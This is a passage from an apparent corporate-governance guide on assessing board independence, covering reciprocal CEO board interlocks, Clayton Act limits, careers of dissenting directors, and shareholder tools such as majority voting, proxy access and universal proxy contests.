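| Murdoch wasn't independent | Probably fails | Family vacations may not be enough, as in *Beam v. Stewart* |
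| Denholm and Buss acted as if beholden | Fails | The evidence was mostly about conduct that came out in the lawsuit |
| Shareholders weren't fully informed | Probably survives | A vote protects a conflicted deal only if shareholders were properly informed |

The most important change would be that Musk would no longer count as a controlling shareholder, so the Section 144(d)(2) presumption would depend on each director's ties to Tesla instead of to Musk. The shareholder would need the kind of detail that was missing in *Ayers*. Public filings would provide some of it for Gracias, but they might not mention the loan or the shared holidays.

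With nine directors, the shareholder would have to show that five couldn't judge the claim impartially. Musk, Kimbal and Gracias make three, so the shareholder would need two more from Ehrenpreis, Murdoch and Jurvetson, whose former venture capital firm had invested in Tesla and other Musk businesses. That is possible but far from certain, so a judge today might well dismiss the case before anyone had to testify about how the board negotiated.

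## Look for executives who sit on each other's boards

When two chief executives sit on each other's boards, each helps decide the other's pay and whether the other keeps the job. This arrangement, called a reciprocal interlock, gives both a reason to be lenient. Most of the ties in the Tesla case were one-sided, because Musk had far more to offer his directors than they had to offer him. A reciprocal interlock also differs from two people serving together on a third company's board, as Foley did with the directors in *Ayers*.

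The stock exchanges' limits apply to executives who sit on each other's boards only when one of them is on the other company's compensation committee. If Stritch joins another company's board but not that committee, that company's executives can still count as independent at Northfield.

### Three ways to trade seats

In *Executive Pay*, Godechot, Horton and Millo looked for three patterns they adapted from anthropologists' work on gifts and marriage. In a direct exchange, executives of two companies sit on each other's boards at the same time. In a delayed exchange, one company returns the favor after the first executive has left the board. In a circular exchange, the favor passes through at least one more company before it comes back.

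All three appear in this invented list of executives and their outside seats:

| Executive | Employer | Outside board | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Stritch | Northfield Pumps | Calder Steel | Since 2021 |
| Dana Moss | Calder Steel | Northfield Pumps | Since 2023 |
| Luis Prado | Harrow Foods | Kestrel Bank | 2015–2020 |
| Joan Pike | Kestrel Bank | Harrow Foods | Since 2022 |
| Amir Sethi | Orrin Paper | Tilden Gas | Since 2019 |
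| Ruth Lang | Tilden Gas | Vale Insurance | Since 2020 |
| Carl Benn | Vale Insurance | Orrin Paper | Since 2024 |

An assessor can find them like this:

1. Turn each row into an arrow from the employer to the outside board, such as Northfield → Calder.
2. For a direct exchange, look for the reverse arrow in the same year. Calder → Northfield completes one in 2023.
3. For a delayed exchange, look for a reverse arrow that ended during the previous five years. Kestrel → Harrow began in 2022, two years after Harrow → Kestrel ended.
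4. For a circular exchange, follow the arrows for three or four steps and see whether they return to the start, as in Orrin → Tilden → Vale → Orrin. Godechot and colleagues ignored longer circles, which they thought were probably accidental.

For a long list, a matrix is quicker. Let *A* have a 1 in row *i* and column *j* if an executive of company *i* sits on company *j*'s board, and 0 otherwise, leaving out executives' seats on their own boards. For each company, the diagonal of *A*² then gives the number of direct exchanges it is part of, and the diagonal of *A*³ gives the number of three-company circles.

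The list has to be complete, because leaving out one company makes its partners look unconnected. The assessor also has to decide whether to count only current chief executives or to include other executives and retired ones. Including them can more than double the number of exchanges.

### How many pairs chance would produce

Some chief executives would end up on each other's boards even if nobody was trading favors. Suppose 500 chief executives each hold one outside seat, chosen at random from the other 499 companies. The chance that any two of them sit on each other's boards is (1/499)², and there are 124,750 possible pairs, so the expected number of reciprocal pairs is

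124,750 ÷ 499² ≈ 0.5.

Under the same assumptions, the expected number of three-company circles is about a third. If 8% of the 500 chief executives, or 40 people, were in reciprocal pairs, there would be about 20 pairs, 40 times as many as chance predicts. The expected number of pairs depends a lot on how many outside seats each executive holds. It rises to two with two seats each and to about four and a half with three.

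But the random baseline is too low, because companies don't pick directors at random from the whole country. Large companies want people who have run large companies, boards often want someone who knows a related industry, and directors prefer meetings they can get to easily. Suppose the 500 companies fall into 25 groups of 20, each with companies of similar size in related industries and the same region, and chief executives join boards only within their group. Each group then produces about half a pair, so the total is about 13. Real executives aren't limited to one group, but 20 pairs is still much less surprising than the random baseline suggests.

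To test how many interlocks would arise by chance, Hallock (1997), in *Reciprocally Interlocking Boards of Directors and Executive Compensation*, randomly reshuffled the directors of America's largest companies 999 times. The actual number of interlocks was five times the simulated number. His simulation overestimated accidental interlocks by including executives who sat on their own company's board, but underestimated them by ignoring company size and location. Size mattered, since 33% of the companies in the more valuable half of his sample had an interlock, compared with 8% in the other half.

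Godechot and colleagues adjusted for how many seats each company gave and received. In a typical year, the chance that company A had an executive on company B's board was about 0.013%. If B had already placed an executive on A's board, the chance was about 4%. Much of that gap came from seats that continued from one year to the next, but after accounting for this the odds were still 3.6 times as high. This is good evidence that companies tended to reciprocate, though it doesn't show why.

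### Pay and job security

Hallock's data covered 9,804 board seats held by 7,519 people at 773 companies in 1992. About 8% of chief executives sat on another company's board while that company's chief executive sat on theirs. When he counted any current or retired employee, about 20% of companies had an exchange of this kind. The table gives his estimates of how much more salary and bonus the chief executives of these companies received.

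| | Chief executives on each other's boards | Any employees on each other's boards |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | 46% | 34% |
| After adjusting for company size, industry and the chief executive's age and experience | 7%, possibly by chance | 10%, possibly by chance |
| Same, but counting exchanges between business partners as no exchange | 17%, possibly by chance | 12%, weakly significant |

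Most of the raw difference arose because interlocked companies were more than twice as large as the others, and large companies pay more. The last row is meant to cover only exchanges with no obvious business reason. Hallock found business links, such as supply contracts or joint ventures, behind 36% of the exchanges between chief executives. The 17% premium for the rest is the study's best-known number, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero effect. Hallock found no sign of a premium in total pay, although that measure included gains from exercising stock options, which vary widely from year to year.

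His results for less visible pay are more suggestive. Insurance policies, club memberships, vested restricted shares and similar items were worth 57% more where any employees sat on each other's boards, a statistically significant difference. Directors may find it easier to favor a colleague with these items than with salary, as Bebchuk and Fried's account of camouflage would predict.

In *Why Do CEOs Reciprocally Sit on Each Other's Boards?*, Fich and White (2001) found that chief executives sat on each other's boards at about one large company in seven in 1991. This is higher than Hallock's 8%, probably because the two studies included different companies. These exchanges were less common where the board met often or the chief executive got much of their pay in stock options. They were more common where directors held many outside seats, which would also happen if seats were filled at random.

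In a separate article, Fich and White reported that chief executives earned more and left less often when their boards had more "mutual interlocks". Two boards have a mutual interlock when they share at least two directors, even if neither chief executive sits on the other's board. General Motors and Delta Air Lines, for example, shared two directors in 2002. About 87% of the 366 companies in the study had at least one such link, so the finding is weak evidence about the much rarer cases in which chief executives sit on each other's boards.

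The size of the pay effect is also doubtful. Fich and White put it at about $143,000 per mutual interlock, or 13% of average salary and bonus. The average board had 12 of these, which together would add $1.7 million, more than the average salary and bonus of about $1.1 million. The finding on departures is based on only 33 cases and doesn't separate dismissals from other exits, except by adjusting for age.

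Godechot and colleagues have the strongest evidence that exchanges affected pay. They followed 3,395 American companies from 1990 to 2015 and compared each executive's pay with their pay two years earlier, as the company entered or left an exchange. This controls for any fixed differences between companies or people, which Hallock could not do with a single year of data.

Before 2004, direct exchanges raised bonuses by about 22% and total cash pay by about 6%. Delayed exchanges raised cash pay by about 7%. These effects disappeared after 2004, when new exchange rules kept executives who had traded seats off each other's compensation committees. The effect of circular exchanges, which the rules didn't cover, continued. But only 59 companies were ever part of one, so that result depends on very few cases.

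The change in 2004 fits the idea that executives had been doing each other favors through those committees. But other reforms arrived at the same time, and the companies that kept their exchanges may have been unusual, so the evidence isn't conclusive. Executives in direct exchanges ended up with lower bonuses than their peers. Godechot and colleagues suggest that boards were overcorrecting for a bias they had become aware of. That is possible, but ending the favors should by itself have reduced the premium only to zero.

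Even before 2004, the total cost was small. Without these premiums, bonuses across the sample in 2000 would have been about 2% lower.

### Alliances or favors

Two companies may also trade board seats for good business reasons. A pump maker that depends on one steel supplier might want its chief executive to hear about production problems early, and the supplier might want to know what its customer is planning. Trading seats can also show that both companies are committed to the relationship. A chief executive who built a valuable alliance this way might deserve higher pay.

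This explanation is more convincing when the companies have a large contract or joint venture, but one executive on one board can already carry information in both directions. So an assessor should ask why the companies needed the second seat and why the chief executives had to fill both themselves.

If the alliance is valuable, the company's results should eventually improve. Godechot and colleagues found almost no improvement in sales, income or return on equity over the next two years. Fich and White doubted the alliance explanation partly because boards with more mutual interlocks had fewer directors with ties to suppliers or customers. That evidence is weaker, since a company could manage the same relationships through shared directors instead.

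The departure of one of the executives could be more informative. Suppose Moss retires while Calder keeps supplying Northfield with steel. If Stritch's high pay was a reward for the alliance, it should continue, but if it depended on exchanging favors with Moss, his raises should shrink. One case would prove little, because pay changes for many reasons, but researchers could compare many such departures.

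Chen, Duchin and Fich (2025), in *Interlocked Benchmarking*, used this method to study directors with several seats. They found that boards were more likely to dismiss a chief executive whose company had the worst share returns among the companies its directors served. The effect disappeared after those directors left, so it probably came from them and not from lasting links between the companies. It also disappeared when the researchers replaced each board in their analysis with that of a company of similar size, industry and performance. Connections to other companies can evidently make directors harsher. The dismissals didn't seem to help shareholders, since companies did worse afterwards.

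### What the Clayton Act forbids

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 American antitrust law, forbids one person from being a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time, because that person might discourage them from competing. A chief executive who joins a rival's board breaks the rule even if no executive from the rival sits on the chief executive's own board. The arrangement is illegal per se, which means the government doesn't have to prove any harm.

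The ban exempts small companies and small overlaps. According to Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Antitrust Agencies Continue to Focus on Interlocking Directorates*, the ban applied in 2025 only if each corporation had more than about $51.4 million in capital, surplus and undivided profits, and at least about $5.1 million in competing sales.

Section 8 doesn't stop the chief executives of a bank and a food company from sitting on each other's boards and approving each other's pay. Stritch and Moss can do the same unless Northfield and Calder compete.

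Sharing a director with a competitor is common even though the law forbids it. *Anticompetitive Directors* (Miles, Lemley and Van Loo, 2025) used data that investment funds rely on to identify competitors, and found that 8.1% of companies with at least five known directors shared one with a direct competitor. *Overlapping Directors as a Competition Problem* (Lemley and Van Loo, 2025) puts the number of companies at 2,309. The 8.1% is unrelated to Hallock's 8%, which is the share of chief executives who had traded seats, usually between companies that didn't compete.

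Enforcement of the ban on competitors sharing directors usually ends with a resignation. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission announced that three people had left the board of Sevita Health, which provides services for people with disabilities, because they also sat on the board of its competitor Beacon. Miles and colleagues think resignations are a weak deterrent, because the companies keep whatever they gained before they were caught. They also accept that the ban may be too strict in new industries with few experts.

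The law is less clear when an investment firm puts two different people on the boards of competitors. *Andreessen Horowitz DOJ probe* (Stan, 2026) describes a Justice Department investigation into such an arrangement. Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, sits on the board of the data company Databricks, and his partner Martin Casado sits on Fivetran's. The investigation became public in August 2026. The department had not decided whether to act.

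In November 2026 the delivery company DoorDash agreed to buy its rival Instacart for $17 billion. Garfinkle (2026), in *The $17 billion DoorDash-Instacart deal puts a spotlight on a16z*, reports that each board included a partner from the venture capital firm Sequoia. The partner on Instacart's board was its lead independent director, so an assessor shouldn't assume that a director with that title has no link to a competitor.

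### How common exchanges are now

Exchanges of seats have become rare. Godechot and colleagues found that the share of companies involved in any of the three kinds of exchange peaked at 3.6% at the end of the 1990s and fell sharply after the mid-2000s. They describe exchanges as "almost non-existent after 2013". Their data end in 2015, but the current rate is probably far below the 8% that Hallock found among the largest companies in 1992.

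Stricter independence rules were one cause of the decline. Companies also put fewer of their own executives on their boards, often only the chief executive, and executives took fewer outside seats. Directors in general still often serve on several boards. In Chen and colleagues' sample from 1997 to 2019, 58.7% of independent directors did.

An assessor will therefore usually find no exchange, which is only weak evidence of independence. Executives can return favors that don't appear in a list of board seats, such as a consulting contract or a job for a friend. An exchange is unusual enough to need an explanation. At Northfield, the assessor should find out whether Stritch suggested Moss, whether she sits on the compensation committee, and how his pay changed after she joined in 2023. The assessor should be as cautious about Moss's independence on his pay and dismissal as about Reeve's.

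## See what happens to directors who object

A chief executive can shape a board by easing out critics as well as by helping friends join, as in the earlier model of a self-perpetuating board. Sometimes the threat of removal is enough, because a director who has seen a colleague dropped after an argument has good reason to keep quiet.

Outsiders rarely see boardroom arguments. Board minutes aren't public, and American companies don't have to publish how each director voted. Directors may also settle a dispute before the meeting, so the recorded vote is unanimous. Directors who leave after objecting usually don't explain why in public. Altman's attempt to get Toner off OpenAI's board became widely known only after the board had dismissed him.

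### Resigning in protest

An American public company must file a Form 8-K within four business days when a director resigns or refuses to stand for re-election. If the reason is a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must briefly describe the circumstances and give the director a copy of the filing. The director can dispute the company's account in a letter, which the company must file within two business days. If there was no disagreement, the company has to report only the departure and its date.

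Companies almost never report a disagreement. Eckstein and Granov, in *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, examined 54,404 of these forms, filed between 2016 and 2024 by the companies now in the S&P 500. They found 3,825 resignations of directors and senior executives. The companies attributed four, about 0.1%, to a disagreement. In such cases, the conflict was often already public.

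The true number is almost certainly higher. Eckstein and Granov point to Peter Thiel, who left Meta's board in 2022. Meta's filing mentioned no disagreement, but reporters later learned that he had criticized the company's focus on the metaverse at his last board meeting. Tesla's chief accounting officer, Dave Morton, quit in 2018 after less than a month. He cited no concerns about the company's leaders, but according to later reports, he felt that Musk and other executives had ignored his worries about taking Tesla private. Both may have had other reasons to leave. The sample also leaves out companies that have since dropped out of the index, where disputes may have been more common.

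Directors have legal reasons to leave quietly, or not to leave at all. In a 2013 case about the company Puda Coal, three independent directors had resigned after discovering that the chairman had allegedly taken most of its assets. Their departure left him as the only director. Leo Strine, the judge in the first Oracle case, refused to dismiss a claim that the three had breached their duties. Another Delaware judge ruled similarly that year in a case about Fuqi International, where some directors had resigned over a mishandled investigation. Both rulings came before trial, so they don't establish when directors can safely resign.

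A filing that mentions no disagreement is therefore almost no evidence that none occurred. Suppose 10% of early departures follow a serious dispute and companies disclose one in 20 of those disputes. If a filing mentions no dispute, the chance that there was one falls only from 10% to about 9.5%. At Northfield, the assessor still needs to ask why the director whom Karen Doyle replaced left two years early.

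The early departure itself may be more informative. *Jumping off the Sinking Ship*, a summary by the business school CEIBS of research on Chinese companies, reports that performance tended to worsen after independent directors left early, but not after they left at the end of their permitted six years. Those who left early had probably seen trouble coming, whether or not they had complained about it.

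### Why the best data come from China

Since 2004, Chinese listed companies have had to publish the name of any independent director who votes against a proposal or abstains, along with the topic and the director's reasons. No other major market requires this. Researchers can therefore compare directors who objected with colleagues who voted on the same proposal.

*Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, by Jiang, Wan and Zhao, examines 859 proposals from 2004 to 2012 that drew at least one objection from an independent director. Objections came up in only about 0.6% of board meetings, and 92% of the disputed proposals passed anyway. Chinese independent directors can serve two three-year terms. Those in their first term, who still needed to be renominated, were about five percentage points less likely to object than second-term colleagues voting on the same proposal. Lawyers were the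 most willing to object, and chairs and chief executives of other companies were the least willing.

Ma and Khanna (2013), in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, found that directors were more likely to object once the chair who had appointed them had left. They also found that 27% of objections came in the last 60 days before the chair or the objecting director departed, a period that made up only 4% of the average director's time on the board. Objections were about nine times as frequent in that period as at other times. Many directors had apparently been keeping quiet out of gratitude or fear. But a serious dispute can itself drive a chair or a director out, which may explain some of the pattern.

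It's hard to know how far these findings apply outside China. Most Chinese companies have a dominant shareholder, often the state, and an objection almost always triggers an investigation by the regulator. Khanna and Ma suspect that directors elsewhere object more often, because a company that has to publish objections works harder to prevent them. American objectors may also have more to lose. About half of independent directors in the United States are executives of other companies, compared with 14% in Jiang and colleagues' sample, so an American who needs a new seat probably depends more on the goodwill of chief executives.

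### Do objectors gain or lose seats?

Three studies reached conflicting conclusions about the later careers of Chinese directors. *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* (Du, Hou and colleagues, 2018) used the written opinions that independent directors must publish on major decisions. According to *Dissenting Directors* (Marchetti, Siciliano and Ventoruzzo, 2016), Ma and Khanna also used written opinions, more than 24,000 of them from 2001 to 2010.

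| Study | Objections | Compared with | What happened to objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Votes against and abstentions, 2004–2012 | Colleagues on the same board | 10.7% left before their term ended, against 7.1% of colleagues; they gained 0.15 more new seats within three years |
| Du and colleagues | Critical opinions and abstentions by 294 directors, 2005–2010 | Directors who gave clean opinions, mostly at other companies | 46% were still on the board two years later, against 58%; their total number of seats fell more |
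| Ma and Khanna | Critical opinions, 2001–2010 | Other independent directors | They were more likely to stop being directors anywhere, at an estimated cost of over 10% of annual income |

The first two studies agree on more than their conclusions suggest. In both, objectors were more likely to lose the seat where they had objected, but they kept their existing seats at other companies about as often as other directors did. The results differ mainly on new seats.

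Du and colleagues found that Chinese independent directors who objected lost board seats faster than other directors, but the others lost seats too, at more than half the objectors' rate. Objectors' average number of seats fell from 1.59 to 1.02 in two years, but that figure has no comparison group, and term limits eventually force every Chinese independent director off a board.

The reward that Jiang and colleagues found is also small. A gain of 0.15 seats is about one extra seat for every seven objectors, and objectors also lost seats. Their reappointment rate was 44.6%, compared with 55.6% for other directors. If that gap applies to the 59% of directors who were in their first term, the average objector lost about 0.06 seats through it. Early departures account for a further loss of 0.04 seats, which leaves a net gain of only about 0.05 seats per objector.

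### Why the studies disagree

The choice of comparison group probably matters most. Directors tend to object at troubled companies. In Du and colleagues' data, objectors' companies lost an average of 2.4% on their assets, while the others earned 3.2%. Directors of troubled companies may struggle to find new board seats whether or not they object. Comparing directors on the same board removes this problem, but Du and colleagues' main analysis of seat changes doesn't adjust for the company's condition. Jiang and colleagues therefore have better evidence on how objecting itself affects a director's career.

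The studies also measured different outcomes. Du and colleagues mostly counted the net change in seats, which includes the seat where the director objected. Their separate count of gains was also lower for objectors (0.10 against 0.16), but they describe it as a net gain, so a director who lost one seat and won another may count as having gained nothing. Ma and Khanna's result is about directors who left the market altogether. Exits can rise even while the average objector gains seats. If one objector in ten loses her only seat and two others gain one each, both the number of exits and the average number of seats go up.

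The length of the study window may explain some of the rest. A director can lose a seat within weeks, but an invitation from another company may take years, so a two-year window could show more lost seats relative to new invitations than a three-year window would. The kind of objection is a less likely explanation. Written opinions reveal less about any one director than votes do, because they are often joint and don't bind the board, but Jiang and colleagues got similar main results whether or not a critical opinion accompanied the vote.

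In older research cited by Jiang and colleagues, Steven Kaplan and David Reishus argue that boards keep directors mostly out of loyalty but recruit new ones mostly on reputation. That would give objectors reason to expect both punishment and reward, which fits the finding that lesser-known directors had both the clearest losses and the clearest gains. Investors also seem to value objectors. After adjusting for other differences, Du and colleagues found that share prices rose by about 1.5% at other companies where an objector served. But investors don't usually choose the directors at those companies, and a controlling shareholder may not want a critic.

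Chinese directors had another incentive to object. When regulators punished a company, they also penalized about 44% of its independent directors, but having objected cut a director's risk to about 31%. American directors have less to gain this way because the SEC rarely takes action against outside directors.

### Loud exits, dismissals and the Italian cases

Resigning in protest looks worse for a director's career than voting no. Marchetti and colleagues describe Cassandra Marshall's study of 287 American cases between 1995 and 2006 in which directors resigned over an open disagreement. Those directors had a net loss of 85% of their board seats over the next five years. Eckstein and Granov conclude that the market rewards directors who object and stay but punishes those who resign publicly. This is plausible because companies may see directors who resign publicly as troublemakers. But the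 conclusion relies on comparing Chinese directors who voted no with American directors who resigned. And if Marshall's figure includes the seats the directors resigned from, those seats would account for part of the loss.

Directors who oppose management successfully seem to do better. Jiang and colleagues cite American studies in which directors had better career prospects after their boards dropped takeover defenses or dismissed a poorly performing chief executive. These directors had a majority of the board with them, so their experience is weak evidence about what happens to a lone critic who loses the vote.

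The Italian data show more clearly who objects. Marchetti and colleagues found 54 cases between 2003 and 2016 in which an independent director voted against a decision, abstained or resigned in open conflict with the board. Italian law lets minority shareholders fill at least one seat on a listed company's board if they propose candidates. Directors chosen this way accounted for 42.5% of the objections, but 5.4% of a comparison group of abstentions and resignations without open conflict.

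This suggests that directors object more readily when management and the controlling shareholder didn't choose them. Publicity may explain some of the gap, because the researchers found many cases through the press, and a minority shareholder's director may be keener to talk to reporters. Such a director may also pursue that shareholder's interests instead of everyone's. The objectors were paid more than twice as much as the comparison group, so high fees evidently don't always keep directors quiet.

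### Comparing objectors with their colleagues

A researcher with records from many companies can test whether objecting damages careers:

1. List every known objection and its date, using published votes, resignation letters, court records and press reports.
2. For each objector, find the independent directors who were on the same board that day and didn't object. Prefer those of similar age, in the same term and with a similar number of seats.
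3. Follow everyone for three years, and for five if possible. Record early departures, renominations, other seats kept and new seats gained, all separately.
4. On each board, subtract the colleagues' average from the objector's result. Then average these differences across boards.
5. Repeat the comparison without objections from the objector's last 60 days on the board, because those directors may have been leaving anyway.

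A study would need roughly 400 objectors and 400 colleagues for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.15 new seats between the groups, because directors vary so much in how many seats they gain. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 15% of directors gained one new seat within three years, 6% gained two and 4% gained three.

Silent colleagues are also an imperfect comparison for directors who object. Chinese regulators seem to have been more lenient with a whole board once one member had objected, so the silent directors shared some of the benefit. Directors also choose whether to object, and well-known directors did so more often, with no clear sign that they lost their seats for it. The average penalty among those who objected may therefore be smaller than the penalty that kept others silent.

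At a single company, an assessor has far too few cases for statistics but can list everyone who has left the board under the current chief executive. The list should include each director's length of service, any known objection, whether age or a term limit explains the departure, and who took the seat. The former directors are also worth asking, since a Form 8-K rarely mentions a dispute. If two critics left within a year of objecting while colleagues of the same age stayed, the company should be able to explain why. A board that nobody has left early isn't necessarily safe for critics, because its members may have learned not to object. It is more reassuring if a director opposed the chief executive on something important and the board later renominated them.

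## Check whether shareholders can replace directors

Directors can object more freely if shareholders, rather than the chief executive, decide who keeps a seat. Where nobody holds a majority of the votes, shareholders can in theory replace the whole board. An assessor needs to know how long that would take, what it would cost and how many votes it would need, because directors may behave differently if they think they could be replaced.

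### Voting against a director

The cheapest way for shareholders to oppose a director is to withhold their votes. Most American companies once used plurality voting, under which the candidate with the most votes wins, so a director who runs unopposed needs only one vote. Most large companies have switched to majority voting, under which an unopposed director needs more votes for than against.

A director who loses an election usually stays on the board. In Delaware, directors remain in office until they resign, shareholders remove them or a successor takes over. Companies with majority voting typically require a losing director to offer to resign, but the other directors decide whether to accept. *Consequences to Directors of Shareholder Activism* (Gow, Shin and Srinivasan, 2014) cites research showing that directors who failed to win a majority seldom left, whichever voting rule the company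 used.

Such defeats are rare. Boardroom Alpha's *Universal Proxy Cards* counts 18 directors, at 14 American companies, whom shareholders voted down in 2026 through May 21. Two were at the manufacturer Tredegar, where an investor with 19.6% of the shares wanted the company to sell its businesses. Those two directors won 32% and 35% support, according to Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026).

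Protest votes can still affect who stays on the board. In *All Shareholder Votes Are Not Created Equal*, Heath, Huang and Shu (2025) studied how mutual funds voted on unopposed directors from 2007 to 2020, and whether each director remained on the board three years later. When an active fund, which picks its own investments, voted against a director, the director's chance of staying was 2.6 percentage points lower. For a passive fund, which has to hold whatever is in its index, the difference was 1.1 points.

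Heath and colleagues think boards fear that active funds will sell their shares and push down the price. The gap in influence between the two kinds of fund was wider where executives' pay depended more on the share price and where the shares were easier to sell. Better-informed funds had no extra influence. The gap remained when the researchers compared funds voting on the same board in the same year, to check whether trouble at a company was both annoying active funds and driving directors out. The gap vanished at the companies whose boards were best protected from shareholders, where opposition from either kind of fund mattered less.

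An assessor should therefore check who voted against a director as well as how many did. American mutual funds have to publish their votes.

### Putting a rival on the ballot

Proxy access lets shareholders nominate candidates on the company's proxy form. In 2010 the SEC adopted a rule that let shareholders nominate candidates this way for up to a quarter of the board if they had held at least 3% of the votes for three years. Business groups sued, and in 2011 a federal appeals court struck the rule down because the SEC hadn't properly assessed its economic effects.

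Shareholders could still ask individual companies for proxy access, and most large companies now have a bylaw that allows it. These bylaws usually let a shareholder, or a group of up to 20, nominate candidates for about a fifth of the board seats after holding 3% of the shares for three years. Investors have hardly ever used them. Hedge funds, the investors most willing to challenge boards, often haven't held their shares for three years, and the bylaws generally exclude anyone who wants control of the company.

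A challenger who wants more than this has to run a full proxy contest. The SEC's *Universal Proxy* (2021) estimates that the median challenger spent about $750,000 on soliciting votes and the most expensive campaign cost $25 million. The first mailing typically cost only about $14,000, so nearly all the money went to persuasion and advice. Costs have risen since. Diligent, a governance software company, puts the 2024 average at $1.6 million for activists (investors who campaign for changes at companies) and $4.4 million for the companies. Contests that went to a vote in 2025 cost companies about $7.24 million on average, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *As Activism Becomes a Year-Round Sport*.

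Until 2022, each side in a contested board election sent shareholders its own form listing its own candidates. As Axios' *Activists' Pyrrhic victory on proxy voting rules* (2024) explains, shareholders had to choose one slate or the other, although a large investor could send someone to the meeting to split its vote. Since then, both sides have had to use a universal proxy card, which lists every candidate. The challenger must also solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes.

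Suppose a company has nine directors and a challenger nominates three people. Shareholders with 30% of the votes want all three nominees, another 30% want none, and the remaining 40% want only to replace the weakest director with the best nominee. Under the old system, the 40% had to pick a side. If they all picked the same one, the challenger would win either three seats or none. With a universal card, the best nominee gets 70% and the other two get 30%, so exactly one seat changes hands.

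### How contests have ended

Sidley's *How Three Years of the Universal Proxy Card Rules Have Changed Proxy* (2025) found roughly this pattern among large and medium-sized American companies.

| Result of the vote | Before the universal card, from 2018 (31 votes) | With it, to August 2025 (25 votes) |
|---|---|---|
| Company won every seat | 61% | 52% |
| Challenger won exactly one seat | 10% | 24% |
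| Challenger won at least half the seats it sought | 39% | 24% |
| Challenger won every seat it sought | 29% | None, except at Masimo |

Sidley, a law firm that defends companies against activists, concludes that boards now risk less by letting a contest go to a vote. The numbers are small. Challengers won at least one seat in 12 of 31 votes before the universal card and 12 of 25 after it, a difference that could easily be chance. Complete victories have nearly disappeared, which is more convincing evidence. Apart from two successive contests at the medical device company Masimo, all four attempts to take control of a board under the universal card failed, whereas half had succeeded before.

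Very few campaigns now reach a vote. *The Recent Evolution of Shareholder Activism in the United States* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) reports that activists launched 57 proxy fights in the first ten months of 2025. Eight went to a vote, and the companies won five of them. *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Saffari, 2026) reports that six of 98 concluded campaigns went to a vote in 2026. Activists gained 58 seats, 57 of them through settlements. *US activists overwhelmingly opted for settlements in 2026 proxy season, research shows* (Governance Intelligence, 2026) reports that, in a different sample, 84 of 85 seats came through settlements.

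A company with no contested elections may still have replaced several directors under pressure, through settlements with activist investors. But a settlement is a deal between the board and one investor, and the other shareholders usually can't vote on the new director until a later meeting. Even when an activist proposed a director, the assessor should ask whether the chief executive could veto names.

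### What a challenge does to directors

Gow and colleagues studied 1,490 campaigns by activist shareholders from 2004 to 2012. At companies that faced a proxy contest, 21.4% of directors had left within about two years, compared with 12.5% at companies that no activist had targeted. The rate was 20.7% where activists asked for board seats but didn't start a contest, and 15.7% where they made no public demand about the board.

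Activists choose companies with problems, whose directors might have left anyway. Gow and colleagues therefore also compared directors whom activists had singled out with others on the same board, and got results consistent with the main ones. They couldn't tell whether directors left because activists demanded it or because the fight had made the job unpleasant.

In *Shareholder Democracy in Play* (2014), a study of American proxy contests from 1996 to 2010, Vyacheslav Fos and Margarita Tsoutsoura found a harsher penalty, with directors losing seats at other companies as well as at the one under attack. On staggered boards, where only some directors face election each year, those up for election during the contest lost more seats than their colleagues. The election schedule was fixed in advance, so this is fairly good evidence that the contest itself caused the losses. Gow and colleagues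 found no loss of outside seats, even when they tried to repeat Fos and Tsoutsoura's analysis on their own sample. The evidence that directors lose the contested seat is therefore much firmer than the evidence that they lose seats elsewhere.

### Staggered terms and advance notice

Suppose Northfield Pumps has a staggered board of nine directors. A challenger needs five seats for a majority but can win only three at one annual meeting, so it has to win twice, a year apart. If it has an even chance each time, its chance of winning both is 25%. In Delaware, shareholders also can't remove directors from a staggered board without cause before their terms end, unless the charter allows it.

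Who holds the votes matters as well as when elections happen. If Paul Stritch and his allies own 12% of Northfield and 80% of all shares vote, a challenger needs a little over 40% of all shares to win. The other shares voted make up 68% of the total, so the challenger must win about 59% of them.

Advance-notice bylaws also make directors harder to replace. They typically require a challenger to name its candidates three or four months before the anniversary of the last annual meeting, with details about the candidates and their backers. Some notice is reasonable because shareholders need time to compare candidates, but a board can ask for so much information that it can reject almost any nomination as incomplete. In 2024 Delaware's Supreme Court refused to enforce a set of these bylaws at the drug company AIM ImmunoTech because the board had adopted them to block a challenger. The court also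 found one of the bylaws, which was 1,099 words long, unintelligible.

Challengers can go to court over a rejected nomination, but that costs more money. Law360's *Empery Digital Loses Bid To Appeal Proxy Fight Ruling In Del* reports that a Delaware judge ordered a digital asset company to put an activist's candidates on the ballot. An assessor should check when a board last tightened its bylaws, because a change made just after an activist appeared is more suspicious than an old one.

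### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Exxon now lets small investors sign a standing instruction to vote as the board recommends at every future meeting. They can exclude contested elections and mergers, and can override the instruction at any time. *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs, 2026) found only one other company with such a program.

Standing instructions to vote with the board could decide a close contest. Suppose institutions vote 60% of a company's shares, with 33% for the challenger and 27% for the board. Small investors own another 30% but vote only 9%, with 7.2% for the board and 1.8% for the challenger. The challenger wins by 34.8% to 34.2%. If the owners of a quarter of the unvoted 21% had signed standing instructions that covered contests, the board would have won by 39.5% to 34.8%.

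The SEC has also changed how it handles shareholder proposals, which investors have often used to seek majority voting and an end to staggered boards. In November 2025 it largely stopped judging whether a company could leave a proposal off the ballot, and said it wouldn't object if the company claimed a reasonable basis for doing so. Companies nonetheless became more cautious. Crozier and colleagues report that they omitted 17% of proposals in the first months of 2026, down from 27% a year earlier, probably because proponents had started suing. In one case a court ordered BJ's Wholesale Club to include a proposal. The SEC later announced a plan to rescind the underlying rule, which would have a much larger effect.

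Fewer of these proposals now pass. Saffari reports that 21 of 217 governance proposals passed in 2026, down from 41 of 170 the year before.

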